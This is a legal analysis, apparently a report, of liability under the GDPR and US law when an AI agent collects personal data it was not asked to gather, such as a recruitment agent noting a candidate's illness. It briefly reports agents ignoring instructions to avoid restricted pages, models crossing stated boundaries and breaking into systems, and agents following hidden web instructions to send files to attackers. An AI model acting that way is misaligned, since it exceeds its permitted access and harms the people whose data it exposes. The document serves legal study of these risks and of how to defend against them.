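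The GDPR allows an organisation to reuse data for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the original one. The firm can't rely on this rule to use the note about the candidate's illness, because it never specified a purpose for collecting the note, so there is no original purpose to compare a later use with.

The EDPB expects scrapers to minimise data before they begin by setting precise criteria, filtering out unnecessary categories and excluding websites that clearly oppose scraping. They should filter again during and after collection. A recruitment firm could do this by giving its agent a list of approved sites and a form with fields only for employers, job titles and dates. The ICO also suggests letting users choose which tools and databases an agent can access, and requiring human approval before it accesses personal information.

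In the AEPD's guest-list example, the organisation could have asked about one name instead of downloading everyone's details. The AEPD also suggests "zero-knowledge" strategies, which can confirm a fact without revealing the record behind it. Few websites offer this, so an agent checking a date on an ordinary web page will also receive the rest of the page.

Minimisation therefore restricts what an agent keeps more tightly than what it reads. Reading is still processing, so the firm must choose sources sensibly. It can defend opening a profile that also lists the candidate's hobbies, but would struggle to defend copying them into her file. Approved lists and forms also make the agent less useful by limiting its freedom, and a firm that wants it to find unexpected sources can't describe them all beforehand.

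### Health and other special categories

Article 9 prohibits processing special category data unless an exception applies, and the controller also needs an Article 6 basis. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), a case about Facebook's collection of data from other websites and apps, the EU Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies even if the controller did not aim to obtain sensitive information. If a company collects data as a block and can't separate the items, the prohibition covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive.

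This counts against a firm that argues its agent found the illness by accident. Its best reply is the exception in Article 9(2)(e), for data the person has "manifestly made public". The candidate wrote the post herself, and if she deliberately made it visible to everyone, the exception may well apply. It wouldn't apply if a friend had posted the news, or if the agent had inferred the illness from a gap in her career. Even when the exception applies, it only lifts the Article 9 prohibition. The firm still wouldn't need the information, so the note would remain unlawful.

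Search engines have a little more room. In *GC and Others* (C-136/17, 2019), the Court held that the prohibition applies to a search engine's operator only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", and in practice after someone asks it to remove a result. The EDPB's draft accepts that this reasoning can sometimes help a company that scrapes training data, on four conditions:

- The processing resembles a search engine's in relevant ways.
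- The company collects special category data only incidentally, despite measures to avoid it.
- It is difficult or impossible to tell beforehand whether the material contains such data.
- The company takes measures within its powers to prevent the data from spreading.

An agent that researches a named candidate would have trouble meeting the first condition, because it isn't indexing the web for the public. It might meet the third when it opens a page, since nobody can know what a post contains before reading it. That reason doesn't extend to writing the note, because by then the agent has read the text, and the firm could have configured it to discard anything about health. The EDPB also expects the controller to delete special category data as soon as it identifies them, so a firm that took no precautions could hardly call the collection incidental.

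Explicit consent is another exception, but the ICO doubts that it will often work for agents, because people must have a genuine choice. If an organisation can't obtain valid consent, the ICO recommends technical limits on what the agent can infer or use.

### Notice to people the agent reads about

When a controller obtains personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned, Article 14 requires it to notify that person. The notice must include the purpose, the legal basis, the categories of data and their source, and whether the source was public. The controller must send it within a month, or sooner if it contacts the person or passes the data to someone else before then. A recruitment firm must therefore notify the candidate by the time it shares its findings with an employer.

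The firm doesn't have to repeat what she already knows. If it told her when she applied that it checks employment dates on public professional profiles, that notice covers version one but not a search of her social media posts. The AEPD adds that an organisation must identify any additional recipients of the data, such as an outside AI service that processes what the agent reads.

Article 14(5)(b) excuses a controller from notifying people individually if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. In one example from the EDPB's draft, a developer that scrapes 20 years of forum posts without direct identifiers can publish a notice on its website instead, provided it also takes protective measures. In another, a developer that collects recent posts from a closed group of 5,000 people, with their names and email addresses, must contact each of them. The recruitment firm can't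 rely on the exception, because it has only one candidate to notify and has her email address.

A firm has a more plausible excuse for not notifying people whose data the agent collects by chance, such as a stranger who shares a name with the person it was looking for and whose profile it opened by mistake. The firm may have no contact details for the stranger, and the GDPR doesn't require it to gather more data just to identify someone. It must still publish a general notice and protect the stranger's interests, most obviously by deleting the data.

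An agent's log can help a firm notify people that it has collected their data. The EDPB considers it good practice for scrapers to publish the addresses of the pages they collected and the dates of collection. A firm whose agent records each page it opens could give a candidate that list. Without such a record, the firm may not know that its agent collected her data.

### Duties that assume foresight

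Reed and colleagues point out that regulation generally assumes an organisation can predict and control the risks of what it does. The duties differ in how much they rely on this assumption.

| Duty | When the firm must act | If the agent collects something unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Specify a purpose | By the time of collection | Too late, unless the purpose already covers the data |
| Identify a legal basis | Before collection | Too late, unless an earlier assessment covers the data |
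| Minimise the data | When configuring the agent and while it runs | The firm can delete the data but can't undo the reading |
| Find an Article 9 exception | Before collection | Depends on the data, for example whether she made them public |
| Give notice under Article 14 | Within a month at most | Still possible if someone discovers the data in time |
| Respond to a request for access or deletion | After the request | Still possible if the firm can find the data |

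This difficulty applies to web scraping generally. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) describes the EDPB's draft as unusually candid in acknowledging that those who scrape data may not always know what they have collected. The EDPB still insists that they be able to demonstrate compliance. If a firm can't predict what its agent will find, the practical answer is to restrict where the agent can look and what it can save. Whether the firm could still be fined or owe damages for personal data collected despite those restrictions is a separate question.

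### Clearview AI and later guidance

The main European enforcement record on scraping concerns Clearview AI, the American face-recognition company. Five European regulators fined it.

| Regulator | Date | Fine | Other orders and later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Ordered Clearview to stop collecting and delete data about people in Italy |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | About £7.5 million | A tribunal overturned the fine in October 2023; a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back |
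| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Ordered Clearview to delete data about people in Greece |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | Added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it had complied |
| Netherlands | Announced September 2024 | €30.5 million | Threatened further penalties of up to €5.1 million; Clearview filed no objection, so it could not appeal |

The regulators rejected the idea that anyone may collect photographs just because they are publicly visible. The British tribunals disagreed about whether data protection law applied to a foreign company whose customers were foreign law enforcement bodies, but not about whether public photographs are personal data.

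The Clearview decisions apply to agents too on that point. They are weaker evidence of how a regulator would judge version one, because Clearview kept a permanent database of faces from all over the web, which few people expect when they post a photograph, while a candidate with a public professional profile expects recruiters to read it.

The Dutch authority took an especially strict view of scraping in May 2024. According to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch web-scraping guidance warns businesses of GDPR breach risks*, the authority considered scraping personal data "almost always a violation" of the GDPR. Someone who posts about an operation, for example, has not given organisations permission to scrape that information. The authority also held that purely commercial interests could not be legitimate interests.

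The EU Court of Justice rejected that second position in October 2024 in *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (C-621/22), a case about a tennis association that had sold its members' data to sponsors. The Court held that a commercial interest can be legitimate if it is lawful, even if no statute specifically protects it. The controller must still pass the other two tests. The EDPB's 2026 draft follows this approach. In one of its examples, a developer will generally pass the balancing test if it adds safeguards and uses only freely accessible material that people have manifestly made public. The 2024 guidance is therefore out of date on commercial interests, but it is still correct that public data are not free for anyone to take.

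In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal has no legal effect unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, and it is separate from the part of the package that amended the AI Act in July 2026. The EDPB's July draft applies the existing GDPR.

A proposed Article 88c would confirm that a controller can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The controller would still have to meet the balancing test, and people would have an unconditional right to object. The EDPB already accepts legitimate interests as a possible basis, so the article would change less than it appears to.

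A more important proposal would add an exception to Article 9 for special category data that end up in an AI system or its training data despite the controller's measures to avoid collecting them. The controller would have to remove any such data it identified or, if removal took disproportionate effort, prevent the system from using them in its output or disclosing them.

Because the exception applies to operating AI as well as developing it, a deployer could argue that it covers sensitive data in an agent's memory. The exception would probably not cover the note about the candidate's illness, because the agent wrote it deliberately and the firm could easily delete it.

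### What a website operator can refuse

A website operator can prohibit agents in its terms of use, block them technically or invoke computer-misuse law. Terms of use work as a contract, so they bind only someone who has agreed to them. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (C-30/14, 2015), the EU Court of Justice held that EU database law doesn't stop an operator from restricting scraping by contract, even if neither copyright nor the special database right protects its data. When an agent logs in with a customer's account, the customer has usually accepted the terms, but it is less clear that anyone has accepted them when the agent reads a public page without logging in.

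A website's robots.txt file is only a request, which software can ignore. A login or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be solvable only by humans) blocks any software that can't get round it. Circumventing such a barrier is much stronger evidence of unauthorised access than ignoring a robots.txt file.

Computer-misuse laws also usually require a person to have acted with knowledge or intent. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, the basic offence requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised. The equivalent EU directive covers intentional access that infringes a security measure. If an agent gets past a login without being told to, a prosecutor may be unable to show that anyone had the required knowledge or intent.

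### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading case on agents and website access is an American one involving Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity before and after Comet's release that the assistant was not allowed in its store. Perplexity chose not to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant's visits.

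Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's site. The judge reasoned that Perplexity had permission from the customers but not from Amazon.

Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), that decision lets a platform revoke a third party's access even if users have given the third party their passwords. A third party that continues to access the platform after a formal warning breaches the CFAA.

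The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026) explained that the court in *Power Ventures* had merely assumed that the defendant accessed Facebook's computers, whereas access was the central dispute in this case. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's machine, and only the browser communicates with Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions.

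The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" covers people and companies but not software. The court therefore treated the assistant as a tool and held that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. Because the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, the court also resolved any ambiguity against liability. It noted that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

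The court limited its decision to these facts. It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its assistant does, or whether a company with more control over its agent would itself be accessing a website. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises suppliers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents visit. A court could therefore treat an agent that browses from its supplier's servers differently from one that does the same task on the user's laptop.

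The ruling is also of limited use for judging uninstructed collection, because the assistant was carrying out specific acts for its user. Suppose a user asked the assistant to buy a kettle and it also copied a relative's address from the account. Under the court's reasoning, the user would still be the one who accessed Amazon, but would not have intended to look up the address.

Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported in August that Amazon had asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity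 back to court* (2026).

The August ruling expressly preserved Amazon's ability to control access through its terms of service. That September, Amazon used the same terms to block Muse, Meta's assistant. Muse's users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had accepted. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself, scrapes account data and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said when it launched Muse that the agent can't see passwords. Amazon's conditions bind its customers, so a contract claim against an agent's supplier probably needs some further link between the supplier and the contract.

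LinkedIn had already found contract law more useful than the CFAA in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*. hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that the CFAA probably didn't prohibit the scraping, because anyone could view the pages without a password. Later that year a district court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping the site.

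### The people on the page

None of these American rulings decided whether the people described on a website could object under data protection law. If a European used Comet and Perplexity received screenshots containing personal data, that would count as processing under the GDPR, even if only the user had "accessed" the website. LinkedIn could permit a recruitment firm to read its members' profiles without giving the firm a legal basis for collecting their data. A candidate could also agree to the firm's search while the website lawfully refused the agent access.

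A website's refusal can still affect the candidate's rights indirectly. In the EDPB's examples, people can expect companies to use their data for training if they post on an open platform that warns them about scraping, but not if the platform prohibits scraping and enforces the ban with robots.txt and CAPTCHAs. An agent that ignores such a ban may breach the operator's terms and also weaken its deployer's case in the balancing test.

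The California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy statute, protects public information much less. Its definition of personal information excludes anything that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public, as well as information from government records and widely distributed media. The exclusion doesn't cover biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge.

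If the recruitment example took place in California, the exclusion would cover the candidate's public profile. It would probably cover her post about the illness too, if she had made it visible to everyone, in which case the firm could keep the note without breaching that statute. The details from the association's members-only pages would more likely be protected, because she had shared them with a restricted audience.

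## Can a controller avoid a fine or damages because the agent acted unexpectedly?

A recruitment firm whose agent records a candidate's illness may accept that it is the controller and that the note was unlawful, but argue that nobody at the firm could have predicted it. This argument might save the firm from a fine, because regulators can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement. It is much less likely to defeat the candidate's claim for compensation, because the firm would have to prove that it was not responsible at all. California expressly bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, but the GDPR has no express equivalent, so the answer depends on its ordinary tests for compensation (Article 82) and fines (Article 83).

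### Fines require fault

Article 83 sets two ceilings for fines. A controller that breaches the basic principles, such as data minimisation or the need for a legal basis, faces a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of organisational duties, such as security or data protection by design, the ceiling is €10 million or 2%. Both percentages apply to the turnover of the whole economic group, so if the recruitment firm belonged to a group with sales of €2 billion, the higher ceiling would be €80 million.

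The actual fine must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The regulator considers how serious the infringement was, how many people it affected, how sensitive the data were, what precautions the controller had taken and how well it cooperated.

The leading judgment on fault is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), case C-807/21. Deutsche Wohnen is a property company with about 163,000 homes. In 2017 the Berlin data protection authority found that the group kept tenants' tax, social security and health insurance data in an electronic archive without checking whether it still needed the data. The authority asked the company to delete the data by the end of the year. The company replied that this was impossible for technical and legal reasons, and in October 2019 the authority fined it about €14.4 million.

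A Berlin court threw out the fine because German law required an offence by an identified representative of the company. The EU Court rejected that requirement. A company is liable for infringements by anyone acting in the course of its business and on its behalf, even if its management neither took part nor knew. But the Court also held that a controller can be fined only if it was at fault. A controller is at fault if it "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", even if it didn't realise that it was breaking the GDPR. The Court also required fault in *NVSC*, the Lithuanian app case, which it decided on the same day (Pingen, 2024, *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Administrative Fines*).

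This makes it easier to fine a company for what its agent did, because the regulator doesn't have to find an employee who chose the data. The Court referred to "persons" acting for the company, and an AI agent is not a person, but it based the power to fine on the controller's responsibility for all processing by the controller or on its behalf.

Someone must still have been at fault, and software can't be negligent, so the regulator would have to show that the firm was careless in choosing, configuring or supervising the agent.

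The fault requirement applies only to fines. A regulator can still reprimand a controller that was not at fault, order it to delete data, or ban the processing. For a firm that depends on its agent, a ban could cost more than a fine.

The UK GDPR uses the same tests, with a maximum fine of £17.5 million or 4% of turnover. The EU judgments discussed here all date from after 2020, so they don't bind British courts.

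### When is unexpected collection negligent?

The recruitment firm could have predicted that an agent with free access to social media, and permission to save whatever seemed relevant, would eventually record something sensitive about someone, though it could not have predicted that the agent would record this candidate's illness. Under *Deutsche Wohnen*, the regulator would ask about the firm's conduct in deploying the agent on those terms.

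The risk is now public knowledge. In February 2026 the AEPD warned that "Deep Research" agents, which can read hundreds of web sources on their own, may compile exhaustive reports on individuals without a legal basis. It also told organisations to assume that complex systems will fail at some point. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of incidents since July. A firm could plausibly claim surprise if it gave an agent unrestricted web access in early 2025, but would have trouble doing so if it gave that access in December 2026.

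Deployers know less about the faults of particular models, which developers often keep to themselves. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's argument that many, perhaps most, AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system can explain itself. This argument is more convincing when applied to why an agent made a mistake than to what kind of mistake it might make. A firm can know that social media posts contain health information without understanding a model's reasoning.

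In version one of the recruitment example, where the agent only checked employment dates on a public profile, the firm probably committed no infringement, so the question of fault doesn't arise. In version two, the firm was probably negligent in letting the agent save the note if it had set no limits on sources or on what the agent could save. Negligence would be much harder to show if the firm had blocked social networks and filtered out health data, and a faulty update had then disabled both controls without warning.

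In version three, the agent copied members-only pages that the firm had told it to avoid. Whether the firm can avoid a fine or damages depends on how it enforced that ban. Reed and colleagues argue that a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions can't be enough, and that the controller must use technical means to keep the agent within the expected limits. The firm could easily have blocked the association's website. An instruction in a prompt is a weak precaution now that Anthropic has published tests in which its models crossed stated boundaries to finish a task.

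Article 25 of the GDPR is a better basis for this point because it requires controllers to build data protection into a system when they choose it and while they use it. The two enforcement cases that Reed and colleagues cite don't establish the point. In the first, the Hamburg regulator fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million in 2020 over records of employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs that human managers had made. In the second, the ICO investigated Snap's risk assessment for a chatbot and ended the investigation in 2024 without a fine after Snap improved the assessment.

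If the firm's logs already contain one note about an illness and the firm changes nothing, a second such note is not unexpected, and the firm is probably negligent. The fault test also covers controllers that should have known, and a firm without logs has little evidence that it took care. Both points weaken the perverse incentive that Reed and colleagues see, which arises because an organisation that barely monitors its systems can plausibly claim ignorance.

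### Compensation and the excuse in *juris*

Under Article 82, a claimant must show that someone infringed the GDPR and that the infringement caused them damage. They don't have to prove negligence, but a controller can escape liability only by proving that it was "not in any way responsible" for what caused the damage. A regulator must establish fault to fine the recruitment firm, whereas if the candidate sues, the firm must prove that it was not responsible.

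*GP v juris GmbH* (C-741/21), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2024, shows how hard it is for a controller to avoid damages by blaming unexpected conduct. A self-employed lawyer used a legal database run by the German company juris. In November 2018 he objected to its use of his data for marketing, but he received two advertising leaflets in January 2019 and another in May. He sued for the cost of a bailiff and a notary, and for losing control of his data. juris replied that it had a system for handling objections, and that either an employee had failed to follow instructions or acting on his objections sooner would have been too burdensome.

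The Court held that a controller can't escape liability by pointing to a mistake by someone under its authority. Kliemt's *Employers liable for employees' GDPR errors* (2024) explains that the controller must not only give its employees the right instructions but also make sure they follow them.

A deployer could argue that *juris* does not extend to software because the provisions behind it concern people. Article 29 forbids "any person" under the controller's authority to process data without instructions, and Article 32(4) requires the controller to make sure that natural persons comply. No equivalent provision mentions software. But Articles 24 and 25 require appropriate measures for the processing as a whole, including the tools that carry it out. It would also be odd if a company were liable when a clerk ignored an instruction but not when a program that replaced the clerk did the same.

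The purpose of Article 82 also counts against the deployer. The German court that referred *juris* worried that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if a controller could avoid liability just by blaming an employee. Letting a controller blame software it chose would weaken the right further, because the candidate can't sue the software.

*Juris* may leave one exception. Taylor Wessing's *Data breaches not excused by employee error* (2024) suggests that a controller might avoid liability if the employee acted outside their duties and on their own account, a point the case did not raise. An AI agent doesn't act on its own account, so this exception is unlikely to help a deployer, even if the agent's behaviour was bizarre. The Court hasn't yet applied *Juris* to an AI agent, but the reasoning probably carries over.

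### When an outsider caused the collection

A firm has a better chance of avoiding liability if an attacker hid instructions in a web page and the agent followed them. The closest case is *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21), decided in December 2023. According to *Cybercrime* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, hackers broke into the Bulgarian tax authority's systems and published data about millions of people, one of whom sued.

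The Court held that a successful attack doesn't prove that the controller's security was inadequate. The controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate, and a national court must examine them in substance. Even when an outsider is involved, the controller may have to pay compensation unless it proves that it was not responsible for the damage, according to a summary in eucrim, a European law journal. The Advocate General in the case had called for a high standard of proof, according to SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties*.

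If hidden instructions made the recruitment agent send candidates' files to an attacker, the firm would need evidence of how it had separated web content from instructions, what it had tested, and what it had allowed the agent to send. It could hardly claim that such attacks were unknown, since the AEPD describes them at length.

The judgment is less useful to a firm whose agent acted unexpectedly without being attacked. The security duty is to take appropriate measures, so a controller that has taken them has complied even if a breach occurs. But taking precautions doesn't satisfy the duty to have a legal basis. If the agent stored details of the candidate's illness and the firm had no legal basis for keeping them, the storage was unlawful, however good the firm's security.

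### What counts as damage

An unlawful note alone doesn't entitle the candidate to damages. In *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21, 2023), the Austrian postal company used an algorithm to infer people's political leanings from social and demographic data. One man felt insulted by the party affinity it assigned to him and claimed €1,000, although the company hadn't passed the inference on to anyone. The Court held that an infringement alone is not damage, but that national courts can't require damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

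The Court took the same approach in *juris*. The law firm William Fry notes that claimants must prove that they suffered actual damage and that the controller's actions caused it.

If the recruitment firm rejected the candidate because of the note, she could claim lost earnings, but she would have to show that she would otherwise have got the job. Distress is easier to prove. Fear of future misuse can also count as damage, though *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), a case note on the Bulgarian judgment, stresses that the fear must be well-founded and specific.

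A claim is most doubtful when the claimant has lost control of the data but can show no other effect. German courts accept loss of control as damage even when the data have not become public. Germany's Federal Court of Justice did so in February 2025, in a case where employees of a German state had managed federal civil servants' personnel files without authority, according to Bavaria's data protection commissioner (BayLfD, 2025). A note that only the recruitment firm's staff could read might therefore be enough to count as damage. This is less clear if the agent deletes the note before anyone sees it.

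Damages are meant only to compensate the claimant. In *juris* the Court held that the criteria for setting fines don't apply to compensation, so neither a firm's carelessness nor its precautions affect the amount. Fines don't require any damage. Meyer (2026) reports in *Newsletter data protection 07/2026* that in February 2026 the Croatian regulator fined a property agency €100,000, partly for training its staff too little and too irregularly, without finding that anyone had suffered harm.

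### What €100 each adds up to

In November 2024, the German Federal Court held that a Facebook user could claim damages for loss of control over personal data alone, without proving misuse or distress (VI ZR 10/24). Unknown people had entered large numbers of telephone numbers into Facebook's contact search to find the matching profiles, and in 2021 data on about 533 million users appeared online. The court indicated that about €100 would be suitable and sent the case back to the lower court.

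Suppose the recruitment firm rents its agent, and the agent saves health notes on 2,000 candidates before anyone checks. Damages of €100 per candidate would total €200,000.

Article 82(4) makes each controller or processor responsible for the damage liable for all of it. A candidate can therefore claim the full €100 from either the firm or the supplier, but not from both. Under Article 82(5), whichever pays can recover the other's share, according to how responsible each was. A processor such as the supplier is liable only if it broke a duty the GDPR places on processors, or acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions.

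Suppose a court holds the firm 70% responsible for allowing access to social media, and the supplier 30% responsible because its software ignored a setting that excluded health data. If all the candidates sue the firm, it pays them €200,000 and then claims €60,000 from the supplier. The table shows how the result changes with the facts.

| Situation | Candidates receive | Firm finally bears | Supplier finally bears |
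|---|---|---|---|
| Both are responsible, 70% and 30% | €200,000 | €140,000 | €60,000 |
| The same, but only 1,200 candidates prove damage | €120,000 | €84,000 | €36,000 |
| The supplier broke no duty or instruction | €200,000 | €200,000 | €0 |
| Both are responsible, but the supplier is insolvent and pays nothing | €200,000 | €200,000 | €0 |
| The firm proves that it was not in any way responsible | €200,000 | €0 | €200,000 |

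Joint liability means the candidates don't have to work out whether the firm or the supplier caused the problem, but it leaves the firm with the risk that the supplier can't pay. If the supply contract caps the supplier's liability at, say, €20,000, the cap doesn't bind the candidates, but the supplier would certainly raise it when the firm asked for its €60,000.

The €100 figure is only a rough guide. The German court told judges to consider how sensitive the data are, how many people received them, how long the person lost control of them and whether the person could regain it. Health data are more sensitive than most of what the Facebook scrapers took, but an internal note reaches far fewer people and the firm can delete it. Courts in other countries may choose different amounts.

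Few people would sue for €100 on their own, and those who never learn about the note can't sue. The sums become serious when many claims are combined or when many firms use the same product. Reed and colleagues foresee that agents built on similar models may make correlated decisions about when to collect or share personal data. If 50 firms had the same problem on the same scale, the total would be €10 million, and the supplier's 30% share would be €3 million.

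### What a careful controller does

The AEPD's guidance contains the most detailed official list of precautions for agents. *Autonomous AI Agents and the GDPR* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, calls the guidance the "current benchmark" and predicts that other regulators will probably expect similar precautions. The AEPD describes the document as introductory, but a controller that ignored the list would find it harder to claim to a regulator that it didn't know what to do.

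A controller should start by assessing the risks. The GDPR requires a formal data protection impact assessment for processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people, and the AEPD doesn't think every use of an agent needs one. A recruitment firm that lets an agent research and evaluate applicants probably would. If the firm already had an assessment for its manual checks, it should review that assessment before bringing in the agent.

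The AEPD also recommends a minimum safeguard called the "Rule of 2". Under this rule, an agent that can process untrusted input, access sensitive information and take automatic action should have human supervision. The recruitment agent does all three if it reads the open web, has access to candidates' files and saves its findings automatically. The firm could meet the rule by requiring a consultant to approve each finding. The rule comes from cybersecurity, so following it doesn't show that the agent collected no more than it needed.

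The table gives some of the AEPD's other measures, with possible uses in the recruitment example.

| Measure | What the AEPD suggests | Possible use by the recruitment firm |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on services | An approved list of tools and sources for each kind of processing | Allow professional networking sites and block social networks |
| Limits on data | Filters between steps that detect sensitive or unnecessary data | Remove health details before the agent saves anything |
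| Limits on memory | Separate memories for different tasks or users, with strict deletion dates | Keep one candidate's details out of searches about another |
| Automatic cut-offs | Stop the agent if it strays from its goal, accesses data in bulk or takes too many steps | End each search after ten pages |
| Testing | Repeatable tests against known correct results, including after updates | Run the agent on invented candidates whose posts mention illnesses |
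| Logs | A record of the sources and data used at each step | Show which posts the agent read and what it kept |
| Human checks | Approval before high-impact, irreversible or unusual actions | Have a consultant review findings before they enter a file |

Some of these measures conflict. Detailed logs help the firm prove what happened, but they store more personal data, possibly about people it never meant to research. The AEPD proposes keeping the necessary records for each processing activity, while shared components such as the language model record only the origin and type of each request.

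A human check does little if the reviewer only clicks "approve". The AEPD expects reviewers to have the authority to change the outcome, the relevant skills and information, and enough time for each decision. It also warns organisations against blaming the reviewer for faults in the system's design. The firm therefore couldn't answer a complaint by saying that a consultant had approved 400 findings that morning. The AEPD also wants controllers to choose measures because evidence shows that they work, rather than add them for show.

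The firm also needs a plan for personal data breaches. The GDPR defines these as breaches of security that lead, for example, to personal data being lost, or being disclosed or accessed without authorisation. A controller must report a breach to its regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected.

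Not all uninstructed collection is a breach in this sense. The note about the candidate's illness may be unlawful even if security didn't fail, and then the duty to report doesn't apply. When the agent enters the association's members-only pages, the association has probably suffered a breach, but it may not know unless the firm tells it. If the agent then sends the contents to an outside service, the firm may have its own breach to report.

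### Does the law really require only due diligence?

The GDPR's main duties, such as the need for a legal basis, look absolute. Reed and colleagues argue that regulators soften them to "due diligence", a standard somewhat higher than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee.

They give two reasons. The first is that regulators publish guidance, and their enforcement policies often state or imply that an organisation that followed it will only have to put things right for the future. The second is that regulators rely on organisations to run systems for managing risk, and because no such system can prevent every failure, a severe penalty for an isolated failure is hard to justify.

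Later events in the *Deutsche Wohnen* case support the argument, at least for fines. In June 2026 a Berlin court found the company at fault but cut the fine from €14.5 million to €900,000. Meyer reports that the court gave the company credit for hiring outside auditors, consultants and IT specialists to adapt its systems, and noted that the infringements occurred only during the GDPR's introductory phase. The court also took the company's cooperation into account (Lauwereys, 2026, *Deutsche Wohnen data fine applauded by German regulator despite big reduction*). The judgment is not yet final.

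A court in Hanover made a similar cut in 2024, according to Clyde & Co's *Record Reduction* (2026). It confirmed that a company had broken the GDPR by filming work, sales and break areas, but reduced the fine from €10.4 million to €700,000. The EU Court has also held that regulators need not impose a fine every time they establish a breach, according to the legal publisher Lexxion.

However, both German courts confirmed the infringements, so diligence reduced the penalty without making the processing lawful. In the Berlin case, the court found that timely deletion had been both technically possible and reasonable to expect, according to BlnBDI's *Landgericht Berlin bestätigt Verstoß der Deutsche Wohnen SE gegen die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung (DSGVO)* (2026), a statement by the Berlin regulator. A deployer that says it can't control what its agent saves should expect a similar finding. The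 leniency for the GDPR's early months won't help a firm that starts using agents now.

Reed and colleagues' evidence about enforcement policies comes from two British regulators, the ICO and the Financial Conduct Authority. Under its policy, the ICO rewards organisations that cooperate and report themselves, but reserves the right to use its strongest powers immediately in serious or high-risk cases. Reed and colleagues also assume that there is guidance to follow, though they acknowledge that the ICO's existing AI guidance predates generative AI. Microsoft, which sells AI agents, funded the research, but they also argue for regulating suppliers, which does little to serve the company's interests.

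The due diligence argument is weakest against claims for compensation. Regulators have discretion over whom to fine, but a court must compensate a claimant who proves infringement, damage and causation, unless the controller proves it wasn't responsible for the event that caused the damage. The company in *Juris* had a system for handling objections but still couldn't rely on its employee's mistake to avoid liability. The recruitment firm could follow everything on the AEPD's list and avoid a fine, but still owe compensation for the notes its agent saved.

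Where a legal rule does depend on care, Reed and colleagues propose that an agent should perform at least as well as a human in the same situation. They reason that organisations already accept the risk that an employee might go rogue. To judge negligence, a regulator could ask whether a competent consultant would have recorded the candidate's illness. This comparison becomes less reliable as the number of searches grows. An agent that is slightly more careful than a consultant but checks a hundred times as many people would still record far more illnesses.

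## What claims exist outside the GDPR, and do they require intent?

The candidate whose illness an AI recruitment agent recorded can rely on the GDPR only if it applies to whoever ran the agent. It may not apply if the firm works entirely in California or Sydney, or if the person running the agent is an exempt private user. She would then need another claim, and several of the obvious ones require proof that the defendant intended to invade her privacy.

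In August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that no one could yet say who is liable when an autonomous agent does this. That is a fair description of torts that require intent, but less so of negligence and privacy statutes, under which liability depends mostly on what a company did rather than what it intended.

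### Intrusion upon seclusion in the United States

Most American states recognise a tort called intrusion upon seclusion. The usual definition comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law. The claimant must show that the defendant intentionally intruded, physically or otherwise, on her solitude or private affairs, and that a reasonable person would find the intrusion highly offensive. The defendant doesn't have to publish anything, because the intrusion itself is the wrong.

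Suppose the recruitment example took place in California. If anyone could read the candidate's posts about her illness, the agent did not intrude by reading them or by saving a note afterwards. She would have a much better claim if she had shared the posts only with friends and the agent had reached them through a friend's account. The professional association's members-only pages are restricted too, but every member can read them and the agent copied only details of past jobs. A court might well find that access unauthorised but not highly offensive.

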